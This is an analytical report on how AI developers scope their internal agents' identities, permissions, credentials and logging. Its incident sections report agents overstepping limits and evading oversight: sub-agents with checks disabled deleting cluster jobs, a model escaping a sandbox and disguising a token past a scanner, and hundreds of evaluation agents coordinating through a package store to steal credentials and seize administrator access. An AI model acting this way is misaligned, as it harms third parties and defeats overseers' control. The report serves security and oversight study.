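Suppose, with invented figures, that Ana in finance and Ben in engineering both ask how much the ten largest business customers paid last month. Ana can open the invoices, and the agent adds them up to $8 million. Ben can't, but he can open tables of customers' seat counts and list prices. The agent may tell him that he lacks access, or it may multiply 200,000 seats by the $50 list price and answer $10 million. The $2 million difference is a discount that Ben isn't allowed to see. The agent summarises its assumptions beside each answer, so Ben may notice that his is an estimate.

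If T is everything the data agent's tools can query, the agent can reach U(Ana) ∩ T when Ana asks and U(Ben) ∩ T when Ben does. This has the same form as U ∩ S for Codex, but Codex on a laptop starts with an employee's permissions and relies on a sandbox to block most of them. The data agent is meant to use all of the employee's permissions for the data it covers, and it relies on the permission system to stop Ana from getting data that only Ben may see.

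Xu and colleagues write that the agent inherits and enforces existing permissions, but they don't say how. There are at least two ways to build this. The agent could pass Ben's own credential to the database, which would then control what he can see, or it could check Ben's permissions itself and then query the database through a powerful account of its own. What happens after a failure depends on which design is used.

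| Design | Normal reach | Reach if the agent's own limits fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex on a laptop, with the employee's login | U ∩ (S ∪ C), plus approved actions | U |
| Data agent passing on the employee's credential | U ∩ T | At most U |
| Data agent with its own account, checking permissions itself | U ∩ T | Everything its account can open |

If Ben may query 300 datasets, a fault in the second design still limits him to those 300, while a fault in the third could expose as many as 70,000. An agent with a powerful account and a faulty check would be a confused deputy. The term "pass-through" fits the second design better than the third, at least for tables. For Slack messages, Google Docs and Notion pages, the agent relies on copies stored with their permissions, and a separate service checks access when someone asks a question, which is closer to the third design.

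When agents call one another, pass-through access has the advantage of capping their total reach, which Anthropic's service accounts do not do. Codex can use the data agent, so its reach includes whatever the data agent will do for it. If every agent in the chain can use only the permissions of the employee who started it, their total reach never exceeds those permissions (U), however many agents take part.

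Information can still spread in ways that table permissions don't cover. The data agent saves corrections as memories, some of which are shared across the company. If Ana teaches it to leave out a customer whose contract has ended, and that correction is shared, Ben may learn about a contract he can't open. An answer in a shared Slack channel is visible to everyone there, including people who couldn't have run the query. OpenAI may have rules for both cases, but Xu and colleagues don't describe any.

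OpenAI also runs some processes without a request from an employee. One gathers past queries, table descriptions and facts drawn from the company's code each day, and others regularly test the data agent's answers. These processes have no requesting employee whose permissions they could use, so they presumably run under some other identity. That identity may need very broad read access, because the agent has to know that a table exists before it can tell an employee that they lack access to it.

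### Grading the answers

The grades below are for the two agents that OpenAI has described in most detail.

| Question | Codex on employees' computers | Data agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose identity? | General: login through the company workspace, with no separate agent identity mentioned | Specific that it has the asking employee's permissions, silent on the account that runs the queries |
| How much narrower than the employee's? | Specific on sandbox limits, silent on any narrower permissions | Specific: no table that the employee can't query |
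| Which systems are closed? | General: one blocked website in a sample, silent on weights and training | Specific for tables, general for documents |
| How long do credentials last? | Silent | Silent |
| Who can widen access? | Specific: the employee or Auto-review for single actions, and administrators for the fixed limits | General: access follows the employee's, but silent on who can connect new sources |
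| Do logs tell agent from person? | Specific for Codex's own records, silent on the systems it enters | General: employees can see its steps and results, but silent on the database's log |

The data agent's grade on the second question is the clearest because "the same tables as the employee" is easy to check, though this access is no narrower than the employee's own. OpenAI has published far more detail about Codex, but a reader would need the employee's own list of permissions, as well as the sample settings, to work out what the agent could reach.

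OpenAI does not say in either post how long its agents' credentials last. Codex's credentials are stored in the keyring, but storing them there does not limit their lifetime. Plumb notes that GitHub gives connected apps tokens that expire after an hour, but OpenAI does not say in either post whether its agents use them.

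## What have Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Chinese developers said?

Microsoft's IT department has published its rules, mostly about office work, for approving, tracking and deleting the agents that employees build. Google DeepMind has a plan for treating its own agents as possible rogue insiders, but its security chief has described agents' access in general terms.

Meta, Amazon, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu have no grades below because we have not yet searched their engineering and security pages. We would need to do so, in Chinese as well as English for the last four, before saying that any of them has disclosed nothing about its internal agents' permissions.

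### Google DeepMind's plan for rogue insiders

In June 2026 Google DeepMind published a roadmap for controlling the agents in its own research organisation. The plan allows for the possibility that alignment fails, and borrows defences that companies already use against malicious employees (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*).

DeepMind sorts the possible damage into three categories. An agent could escape control, for example by setting up a hidden deployment that nobody monitors. It could sabotage its work, perhaps by quietly degrading safety research. Or it could do direct harm, such as copying out model weights or destroying critical assets. The list doesn't show which agents currently have enough access to cause these harms.

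Google DeepMind plans to grant agents permissions step by step, based on verified behaviour, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*. This is relevant to the fifth disclosure question, who can widen an agent's access, but it leaves open who verifies the behaviour and who approves the next step.

John "Four" Flynn, DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, told Kahn why he doubts the simplest arrangement, giving an agent the same permissions as the employee it works for. As companies automate more work, it becomes unclear which employee that is. One agent may also do tasks that belong to several roles, and a company may want to use it across many workflows. Flynn wants an agent's access to change in real time with its task, so that it might be able to open a database for one task but not for another a few minutes later.

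Suppose an agent handles ten workflows, each needing 4 systems that the others don't. Let W₁ be the systems that the first workflow needs, W₂ those that the second needs, and so on. A fixed service account has to cover them all, so

G = W₁ ∪ W₂ ∪ … ∪ W₁₀,

which is 40 systems. If access follows the task, the agent has only 4 systems at any moment. An attacker who took over the agent in the middle of a job would start with those 4 instead of 40.

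The benefit depends on the company knowing which task the agent is doing. If the access system relies on the agent to report its task, the agent could open any of the 40 systems by naming the right workflow. It could also carry information from one job into the next, unless the company clears its memory in between. Flynn's proposal includes a monitor that compares the agent's behaviour with what is normal for each task and cuts off access when it looks wrong.

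It is unclear how much of this DeepMind already uses. Flynn said that "a significant amount of it is in place and underway", which covers both finished and unfinished work, and gave access control as one example. He described task-by-task access as something companies need, so his remarks don't establish that Google's agents have it.

DeepMind has a working prototype of a monitor for coding agents. It has analysed about a million coding-agent tasks and passes suspicious ones to people for review. Most of what it flags comes from agents misunderstanding a request or being too eager to complete it, which matches the cases in Anthropic's internal log. The prototype works asynchronously, so agents don't wait for its results and it can't be relied on to prevent a deletion.

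The prototype is also indirect evidence on the sixth question, whether logs show if an action was taken by an agent or a person. To review a million agent tasks, Google must be able to distinguish them from employees' own work, at least in the agents' session records.

DeepMind labels the roadmap "v0.1" and hopes to add it to its Frontier Safety Framework later. That could give the roadmap more legal weight in California.

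Google Cloud has described internal agents that find and patch weaknesses in software. Some write exploits to test whether a suspected flaw is real, and IT Brief UK reports that these exploits run in an isolated sandbox before developers receive the findings. Other agents draft test programs using the product's logic and existing tests, so they presumably can read at least some of its code. The sandbox is information about S, but it doesn't show what identity the agents have when they read the code or propose a patch.

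### The agents that Microsoft's employees build

Microsoft was using 27,000 agents internally in May 2025, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Microsoft Entra Agent ID* (2025). Microsoft put the number above 100,000 that November. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) reported that it had reached the hundreds of thousands by August 2026. Microsoft's agents may well outnumber its roughly 200,000 employees.

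Microsoft's count includes some very simple agents. An employee can create one on a site in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, and it only answers questions about the content there. The totals don't separate these agents from ones that deploy code.

Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*, a guide from its IT department dated May 21, 2026, calls read-only agents low risk because "their access is tied to their creators' identities and access". Microsoft's identity team argued in a product post that "every single agent needs an identity." Only the guide's statement is about how Microsoft runs its own agents, but the two are compatible, since an agent can have its own identity for tracking while its access still follows its creator's.

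"Tied to" could mean that a creator can't give an agent any file she can't open herself, or that the agent uses its creator's permissions to read files even when a colleague is asking. *How Microsoft Does IT* (Powers, Jangir and Johnson, 2026), a set of slides by three IT staff for a conference in April, lists "User or Maker identity" among the factors in the department's risk assessment, where the maker is the employee who built the agent.

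Microsoft's guide relies on existing data permissions to prevent overexposure. Suppose Maria builds an agent on 20 files, all of which she can open, and shares it with Tom, who can open only 12 of them. If the agent runs as Tom when he asks a question, it can use only those 12, so the permissions would prevent overexposure. If it runs as Maria, it can use all 20, and Tom may learn what is in the 8 files he can't open, so Maria would also have to be careful about what she shares and with whom. One of the limits that reduce this exposure is that an employee who builds a simple agent in a personal development environment can share it with at most 10 people.

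The slides also describe "Agent Users", which are much closer to the AI employees that Clinton predicted in 2025. An Agent User has its own identity, mailbox and file storage. It gets permission to open documents and join meetings, and colleagues share files with it as they would with a person. Its "hiring manager" can decide which people it may interact with.

In April, Microsoft's IT department had no system for managing Agent Users' accounts from creation to deletion, and expected to use Entra, Microsoft's identity product. By August, according to Redmond Channel Partner, Microsoft was developing a role called Agent Identity administrator and acknowledged that its approach to managing Agent Users was unfinished. Neither source establishes how many Agent Users Microsoft uses internally or what they do.

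### Who approves an agent's access at Microsoft?

Microsoft's IT department sorts agents into four risk levels. It approves green agents automatically and lets yellow ones go live before their review is finished. Amber agents have to wait for approval, and red ones need a special exception. The assessment considers how broad the agent's permissions are, whether it can write as well as read, whether it acts outside the company's systems, and how autonomous it is.

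Employees can't approve an app's request for access to Microsoft 365 data, including email and documents, on their own. The IT department vets these apps so that they get only the permissions they need. This is more specific about who can widen access than Anthropic's account of its incident-response agent, in which Clinton named no approver. But these controls may not apply to engineering tools, and under the May guide, software engineers get "the full power of any tool they need".

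Every agent at Microsoft is supposed to have two owners, at least one of them a full-time employee, and the IT department's policy is to delete agents that lose their owners. This is clearer than Clinton's post, which left open whether each of Anthropic's service accounts has a named owner. According to the same Microsoft slides, the company doesn't enforce ownership for the simplest agents, reasoning that little could go wrong if someone else took one over. In August, administrators were using Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, to look for agents without owners.

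Microsoft requires professional developers to register new agents in a company catalogue and expects the agents to comply with policy within 14 days. It acknowledges in the guide that agents tend to fall out of compliance when the policies change. Agents can connect to tools through MCP, and Microsoft puts every remote MCP server behind a gateway, where it can check and block agents' requests in one place.

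Microsoft's logging is harder to grade. Its audit tool records employees' interactions with agents, and administrators took minutes to analyse session activity for the 58,000 active users of a new agent, Cowork. But the April slides describe the department's current monitoring as having "partial blind spots".

The slides don't give a lifetime for credentials. Microsoft deletes an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves, so an agent could exist for as long as the employee stays, which might be twenty years.

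All of this comes from the department that runs Microsoft's office systems, and its risk assessment has no entry for model weights or training runs. Microsoft AI, the division that trains the company's own MAI models, may have different rules for agents that work on those models.

### A code of conduct and an emergency brake

Microsoft AI published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on September 14, 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the code would require MAI models to accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and to stay within their authorised scope. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* adds that a model would not be allowed to set its own goals or expand a task beyond what someone had authorised.

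These rules govern how a model behaves but don't change its permissions. For example, an agent might run on the login of an engineer who can open 40 systems, when its task needs only 2. Under the code, the model should use only those 2, but it could still open the other 38 if it didn't follow the code. A limit on access would block those 38 whatever the model tried to do.

Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that a model would have to treat any violation of the code as a failure, and that this rule is meant for models that go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. The rule addresses a real problem. If training on it worked, fewer agents would go looking for extra credentials after a login error.

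Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and accepts that written objectives can't guarantee alignment. It had not trained any model on the draft at the time of publication. It invited comments for six weeks and planned to use a revised version from 2027. Among other questions, it asked how the code should deal with systems of several agents. "Authorised scope" is especially hard to define in such systems, as when Anthropic's incident-response agent got another agent to write a fix.

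The code would also not cover some of Microsoft's own agents. It applies to MAI models, but the IT department's guide lists custom Azure OpenAI models as an option for agents that employees build with the more advanced tools. Agents running on those models would still need the department's approval where the rules require it.

Four weeks later, in an essay on X on October 10, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, urged companies to treat AI models as insider risks, because any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised", as quoted in Financial Express' *Insider risks*. Clubic's *Pour le patron de Microsoft, l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite* lists the controls companies already use for such insiders: establishing identity, limiting privileges, logging activity and keeping systems separate. Nadella wants these controls outside the model, following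 a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or alter the mechanisms governing its permissions.

Nadella set out seven principles. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026), one is that a model should not be able to grant itself permissions. Anthropic has reported that much the same limit applies to Mythos Preview. Another principle is that every meaningful action should leave tamper-resistant evidence that people can read. Nadella also asked for an "emergency brake". *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI* (Mijares Torres, 2026) quotes him as saying that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. He offered these principles as advice to companies, and they are not evidence that Microsoft's own agents meet them.

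Nadella and Flynn both compare agents to insiders, but the comparison supports different designs. Microsoft's Agent Users resemble staff, with an account and a manager, which should work well for an agent with a single stable job. Flynn is worried about agents that move between jobs. A staff-like account for such an agent would accumulate the permissions needed for every job.

### Grading the answers

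Google DeepMind's grades are based on what Kahn and The Decoder reported, and the 35-page roadmap may contain more. Microsoft's simpler agents and its Agent Users have separate columns because their identities work differently.

| Question | Google DeepMind's agents, in press accounts | Microsoft's employee-built agents | Microsoft's Agent Users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose identity? | Not covered | General: the creator's or the user's | Specific: their own |
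| How much narrower than the employee's? | General: access should depend on the task | Specific for read-only agents: tied to the creator's access | General: permission-based, with no comparison |
| Which systems are closed? | Not covered | Specific for SharePoint agents, which stay within their SharePoint environment | Silent in the slides |
| How long do credentials last? | Not covered | Silent in the slides | Silent in the slides |
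| Who can widen access? | General: step by step, after verification | Specific for Microsoft 365 data: IT vets apps, and employees can't consent alone | Silent in the slides, apart from the manager's control over contacts |
| Do logs tell agent from person? | General: a monitor reviews coding agents' tasks | General: audit records exist, with blind spots in monitoring | Silent in the slides |
| Latest statement | June 2026 | August 2026 | April 2026 |

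### Why a seller of identity products may say more

Microsoft calls its IT department "Customer Zero" because it tries the company's products before other customers do. David Johnson, who worked on the April slides, said in November 2025 that large customers often ask how Microsoft governs its own agents. A public answer therefore helps to sell Agent 365, which costs $15 per user per month, or $1.8 million a year for a company with 10,000 users.

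The same motive may explain why Microsoft publishes its weaknesses. The slide that mentions blind spots has a column for the present and one for the future, in which Agent 365 or other Microsoft products fill most of the gaps. The admissions are probably accurate, since Microsoft would gain little by inventing faults in its own IT department. But it has less reason to mention weaknesses its products can't fix in a sales talk, so the list may be incomplete.

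Marketing also makes it harder to tell internal practice from product features. The summary of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), which covers the company's security programme, describes identities with limited access for "enterprise AI agents". This refers to what an Entra feature can do for any customer, but readers could mistake it for a statement about Microsoft's own agents.

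A company that sells agent identities doesn't necessarily disclose its own agents' permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that Google introduced the identities for customers in April 2026, but Kahn's article two months later does not mention whether DeepMind's own agents use them. Microsoft, which sells Agent 365, also has an IT department that regularly publishes accounts of its work and has hundreds of thousands of ordinary office agents to write about. Most Agent 365 buyers have similar agents, but few train frontier models, so they have little reason to ask what an agent on Microsoft's training clusters can reach.

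## What have incidents revealed about agents' actual access?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described incidents in which their own agents did damage or got past a restriction. These accounts include details that the companies' frameworks and engineering posts leave out, such as an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging and access tokens that OpenAI's systems issued for a year.

### Deleted jobs on an Anthropic cluster

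Some time before mid-July 2026, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents to do parts of the work, with their permission checks turned off because of old instructions that nobody had revisited. One of the sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises the company's account.

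Turning off Claude Code's permission checks doesn't give the agent's identity any new permissions. The sub-agent could delete those jobs because its identity already had permission to delete them.

The summary doesn't identify whose login that was, but an agent that an employee starts on a cluster would most likely use the employee's. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. If the other jobs belonged to the same employee, the cluster's permissions may have been ordinary. If they belonged to colleagues, then one employee's login allowed that person, and any agent using it, to delete other people's jobs.

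Anthropic can't confirm that the deletion was a mistake because it has no monitoring record of it. It was not logging this employee's AI use, and its offline monitoring, which examines agents' activity afterwards, didn't cover the employee or the sub-agents. Anthropic discovered the deletion because the jobs were gone. Clinton wrote in July that every tool call goes to Anthropic's central security log, so either this employee's use was an exception or Anthropic had extended its logging by then.

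The incident also shows a limit of one of Anthropic's rules. By default, auto mode blocks an agent from editing its own permission settings, but the main agent didn't need to do that because it could start other agents that had no checks at all.

Anthropic now has blocking controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping the checks. Its offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. The company later reduced standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data, but it's unclear whether those systems included this cluster.

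In April, Anthropic had mentioned two occasions when Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. This incident may have been one of them. If so, the April update left out the sensitive cluster, the missing logs and the disabled checks, which are the details that matter most for judging the agents' access.

### Tokens in the Opus 4.6 pilot

In a much shorter account, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 aggressively acquired authentication tokens during internal pilot use. In the passage NDTV quotes, Anthropic also mentions rare cases in which the model sent unauthorised emails to complete a task.

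An agent can collect a token only if it can read the place where someone left it or get a system to issue one. At least some of the pilot agents could therefore obtain extra credentials. Clinton's principle that an agent's environment should never hold a credential worth stealing is meant to prevent this. But because the tokens' owners are unknown, the remark is better evidence of the model's behavior than of how broad its permissions were.

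In its sabotage report, Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its most capable model and the one it used most internally, so the habit did not keep the model out of everyday work. Auto mode's checker is one safeguard against the habit.

### A pull request from inside a sandbox

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI described the behaviour of an unreleased model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's rules call for a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up when it did. After about an hour, this model found a weakness in the sandbox and opened the pull request on the public GitHub site.

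OpenAI is specific about the sandbox failure, but it doesn't say whose identity the model used on GitHub. GitHub accepts pull requests only from an account, so the model must have used a credential that GitHub recognised. The credential could have belonged to an employee, a company bot or somebody else. It is also unclear why an agent that was supposed to have no outside access could get one.

Revoking an agent's credential doesn't undo what the agent has already published with it. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

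In another task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then disguised the token to get it past the scanner. OpenAI doesn't say whose token it was or whether the model was supposed to have it.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes before restoring limited access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, added a monitor that can pause a session until the user decides whether to continue, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. These changes concern behaviour and oversight. OpenAI may also have narrowed the model's permissions, but it doesn't mention doing so.

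The best evidence about those permissions comes from the sessions that OpenAI replayed, in which the model got into other machines used by the employee it was working for, but not into colleagues' machines. It also issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on one machine, but the command timed out. The limit on colleagues' machines would have protected their work, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a permission protected the employee's own work.

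### From installing packages to Hugging Face

The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had been involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. These agents nominally had very little access. Each ran in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection, and could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. By design, many workloads used the same credential for the store.

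*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the minimal permissions needed to install packages also let agents leave messages in the store, which was enough for them to find each other. Roughly 1,200 agents used it as a message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Nobody had given them permission to send messages, so a list of their permissions would probably have included installing packages but not messaging.

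The earlier formula for what an agent can bring about, R(A), doesn't capture what happened next. It combines the permissions of every agent that A can reach by message. These agents started with much the same permissions, so combining all 1,200 sets produces a set hardly bigger than any one of them, and the message board barely increased R(A).

The formula leaves out the credentials that agents find and share. Let K be the set of credentials that anyone on the board has found, and let P(k) be the permissions that come with credential k. The agent's reach is then

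R(A) ∪ P(k₁) ∪ P(k₂) ∪ … for every k in K.

On July 10, one agent posted a message with 14 of Hugging Face users' working credentials, which it had found in a public dataset. Every agent that read the message could then use all 14. The table, based on OpenAI's August technical report, shows how the agents' access grew.

| Date in 2026 | What agents could reach | Whose identity or access they used |
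| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the incidents | Software packages | A credential shared by many workloads |
| May 26 | The internet | The package store's own connection, among others |
| June 26 | Administrator functions of the store | An administrator token, then accounts they had created |
| July 10 | Hugging Face, with permission to write | Hugging Face users |
| July 11–13 | 41 production server workers, private code and cluster administration at Hugging Face | Mostly Hugging Face's own production credentials |
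| July 19 | Administration of an OpenAI research cluster | Initially, administrator credentials they had made for themselves |

Only the first row describes access that OpenAI meant the agents to have. The agents reached far more than G, the permissions of their own identity, because they kept acquiring other identities. Least privilege still helps because it gives an attacker less to start from, but it has to apply to every identity an agent might find, including those of the software the agent depends on.

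OpenAI interrupted the sequence once. On July 5, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the store. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store. The company also stopped giving the shared credential to new research workloads. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet by July 8.

They managed this partly because some functions of the rebuilt store accepted requests without a credential. It would have been true to say that new evaluation agents held no credential for the store, but readers would have learned almost nothing about the agents' access. A full account of G has to include whatever a system allows anonymous visitors to do.

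On July 9, the store also issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for one year. Agents tried to use such access to gain administrator rights but failed. The one-year term is one of the very few credential lifetimes in any developer's public account of its agents. By comparison, Anthropic makes privileged cloud identities authenticate again after an hour. The one-year term came from the store, and OpenAI probably never chose it as the right lifetime for an agent's credential.

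### Administrator access at OpenAI

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, separately from the Hugging Face intrusion. On July 19, agents in a sandbox gained full control of the machine it ran on and could then move through the connected environment. In a different evaluation that day, agents running on another unreleased model from the same family as Astra used material that earlier agents had left in the package store to create new administrator credentials. They then became administrators of a research cluster, which supported OpenAI's virtual machine environments, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

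The agents obtained tokens for three more services. One manages OpenAI's secrets in the cloud, another manages cloud identities and access, and the third builds and tests code for the sandbox environment. The identity and access service is particularly relevant to the fifth disclosure question, who can widen an agent's access, because anyone with enough rights there can change what other identities may do. OpenAI doesn't say how much access each token gave, but the agents used the credentials to create public entry points into its cloud network.

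OpenAI describes the result as potentially exposing a limited part of its internal research infrastructure to internet traffic. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* goes further and reports that the keys and credentials exposed some of OpenAI's internal data. OpenAI says that customer data, product functionality and availability were unaffected, but doesn't mention research data. Its description of the events of July 19 also doesn't establish which secrets the agents could have opened, or whether they could have reached model weights. Wijk and colleagues couldn't resolve this because their review didn't cover the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

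The identities in the logs made the episode harder to understand. The July 19 alert was for unusual activity by roles belonging to the package store, and investigators had to trace it back to an evaluation. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. This complicates the sixth disclosure question, whether logs distinguish agents from people, because an agent that can create accounts can also choose the name that appears in the log.

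The Codex settings OpenAI had published in May were for employees' computers, and the evaluation agents ran without Auto-review or the other safeguards used in production. In response to the incident, OpenAI removed the package store from that research environment and required stronger sandboxes. It is also adding controls that stop research workloads from changing their own network boundaries, monitoring identity and access activity more consistently, and clarifying who may stop an evaluation or approve restarting it. These are specific improvements to S, the limits around a running agent. The plan covers G in much less detail, because it doesn't list what a research workload's identity can open today.

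### Why incidents can reveal more than planned disclosure

When a company explains the steps of an incident, it also discloses part of its access system, even if that was never the document's purpose, because each step depended on some permission or some failure. For example, an account of an agent deleting jobs shows that the agent could delete them, while a safety framework can refer to "restricted permissions" without naming any.

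Outsiders may also have their own evidence. Hugging Face announced its break-in on July 16, five days before OpenAI disclosed its role, and Hugging Face's investigation had found OpenAI's hostname. OpenAI then faced public demands for more information. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident on July 23, and that OpenAI signalled the next day that it would release more details. The technical report came out about a month later.

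More public traces turned up later. Engineers at Parse, a startup, found nearly a million shortened web links that the agents had created during the attack, according to DT Next's *How OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the deleted cluster jobs this way. Anthropic chose to publish that incident, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to check their own systems.

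### What the published incidents leave out

Damage by an agent is easier to notice than reading. The Anthropic sub-agent deleted jobs that people expected to find. If it had only read a sensitive file, nothing would have been missing, and the same gap in logging would have left Anthropic with no record. Published incidents probably overrepresent deletions and break-ins relative to reading, although read access may be the more common permission.

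Monitoring adds a bias of its own, because Anthropic's offline monitors examine different kinds of activity at very different rates. According to the security commentary, one monitor samples 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. If an agent takes n relevant actions and the monitor samples each one independently with probability p, the chance that it examines at least one is

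1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For ten actions, this is about 94% at the higher rate and 2% at the lower one. These figures assume independent sampling, which may not hold in practice, and a monitor can examine an action without flagging it. For the employee on the sensitive cluster, p was zero, so no action would have been sampled, however many there were. The commentary adds that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

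A single fault can disable a safeguard and also conceal the failure. For nearly a year, a setting stopped Anthropic's biological classifiers from blocking anything in traffic from its human-feedback contractors. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. That incident involved people's use of models rather than agents' permissions, but a faulty permission check could go unnoticed in the same way.

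Staff may not recognise a problem even when an alert works. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about the evaluation agents' network activity, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. If the agents had stopped at the end of June, the public might never have heard about their access.

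Incidents also show only the times when agents misused their access, which can be a tiny share of the times they had it. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three cases of unauthorised access to real outside systems, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. That is a low rate of misuse, but the 141,000 matters more as evidence about permissions, because it suggests that unintended access was widespread in those tests. Mowshowitz finds the episode less reassuring about monitoring, because Anthropic didn't notice any of this until events at another company led it to look.

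The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic later learned that its scan had missed some transcripts with internet access. While assembling material for METR in August, it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. A developer that never ran such a search could report no incidents and appear safer. DT Next reports that Meta and Google have acknowledged similar incidents, but differences between the companies' totals would partly reflect how carefully each one searched.

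The best-documented incidents involve OpenAI's evaluation agents, which were assigned to hack, had fewer safeguards than its products, and faced some exercises that may have been impossible. These incidents are useful for learning how sandboxes fail, but they are weak evidence about an agent that answers questions about sales data on an employee's behalf. The public record contains far fewer detailed incidents involving agents of that kind.

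METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is also selective. It lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If Anthropic is right that its sub-agent deleted the jobs by mistake, that case wouldn't qualify, although it is among the most informative about permissions. METR's criterion makes sense for studying misaligned behaviour, but someone studying access would need to include mistakes too.

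Finally, companies decide which incidents the public can read about. Anthropic redacted one incident from its August report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had asked Claude to review the full text, and Claude judged the incident important and said the company could publish it in some form. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with disclosing alarming things it didn't have to, assuming it hadn't silently left out the worst.

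The Indian Express quotes Representative Suhas Subramanyam as saying that reporting such incidents is still voluntary. California does require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but not to the public. According to DT Next, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company expected to spend months verifying further cases and notifying the third parties affected.

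## What have outside evaluators and surveys established?

In May 2026, METR assessed internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to press coverage, staff at these companies often ran agents with the same permissions as an employee.

This agrees with Clinton's account of agents at Anthropic that use employees' logins. It also supports what was previously only the most likely reading of OpenAI's posts about Codex. It adds more for Google and Meta, because press accounts of Flynn's remarks explain why he doubts this arrangement but leave open whether Google's agents use it, and Meta's framework limits who can use a dangerous model but not what the model can access.

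"Often" could mean a third of the time or nearly always. The finding is also about U, the employee's permissions, so an agent with all of them could still be running in a tight sandbox. It doesn't show whether the agents used employees' logins or had their own accounts with equally wide permissions.

CNA reported in October 2026 that a separate review of OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had found that agents could in principle have acted with their user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

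The review is outside evidence that an agent that escapes Codex's sandbox could use all of the employee's permissions, which OpenAI's own posts only implied. In the earlier example, where an engineer could open 40 systems and her agent started with 7, the review suggests that the agent could reach all 40 in the worst case. It isn't evidence that any agent has done so. Fixing the flaws would restore the sandbox's limits but leave employees' permissions as broad as before, unless OpenAI narrowed them at the same time.

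### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has twice asked developers the same three questions about internal deployment, in November 2025 and for its summer 2026 report. It asked whether outside safety tests came before or after "broad" internal deployment, meaning that many teams had the model for normal use. It also asked what level of safety testing the company required for such deployment, and which safeguards. For the safeguards, companies could choose any of these:

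- measures against misuse that work while the model is running
- restricting "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual refusals, to staff who apply with a legitimate research need and get access for a limited time
- logging all inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days
- a written plan to start logging once models reach a certain capability
- analysing all internal use for abnormal activity, including unexpected attempts by AI systems to act in the real world
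- live monitoring that automatically edits or regenerates suspicious outputs

They could also answer "none of the above" or describe something else.

No option concerned an agent's own identity or permissions. The one about helpful-only models comes closest, but it limits which employees can use a model, not which systems the model can use. It does require them to apply, give a reason and accept a time limit, as a good access rule should. The institute could have asked whether companies apply the same rule to an agent that needs a training cluster. The sixth disclosure question is whether logs show whether an agent or a person took an action. The logging options are only partly relevant to it because they cover what a model produces, not how other systems record its actions.

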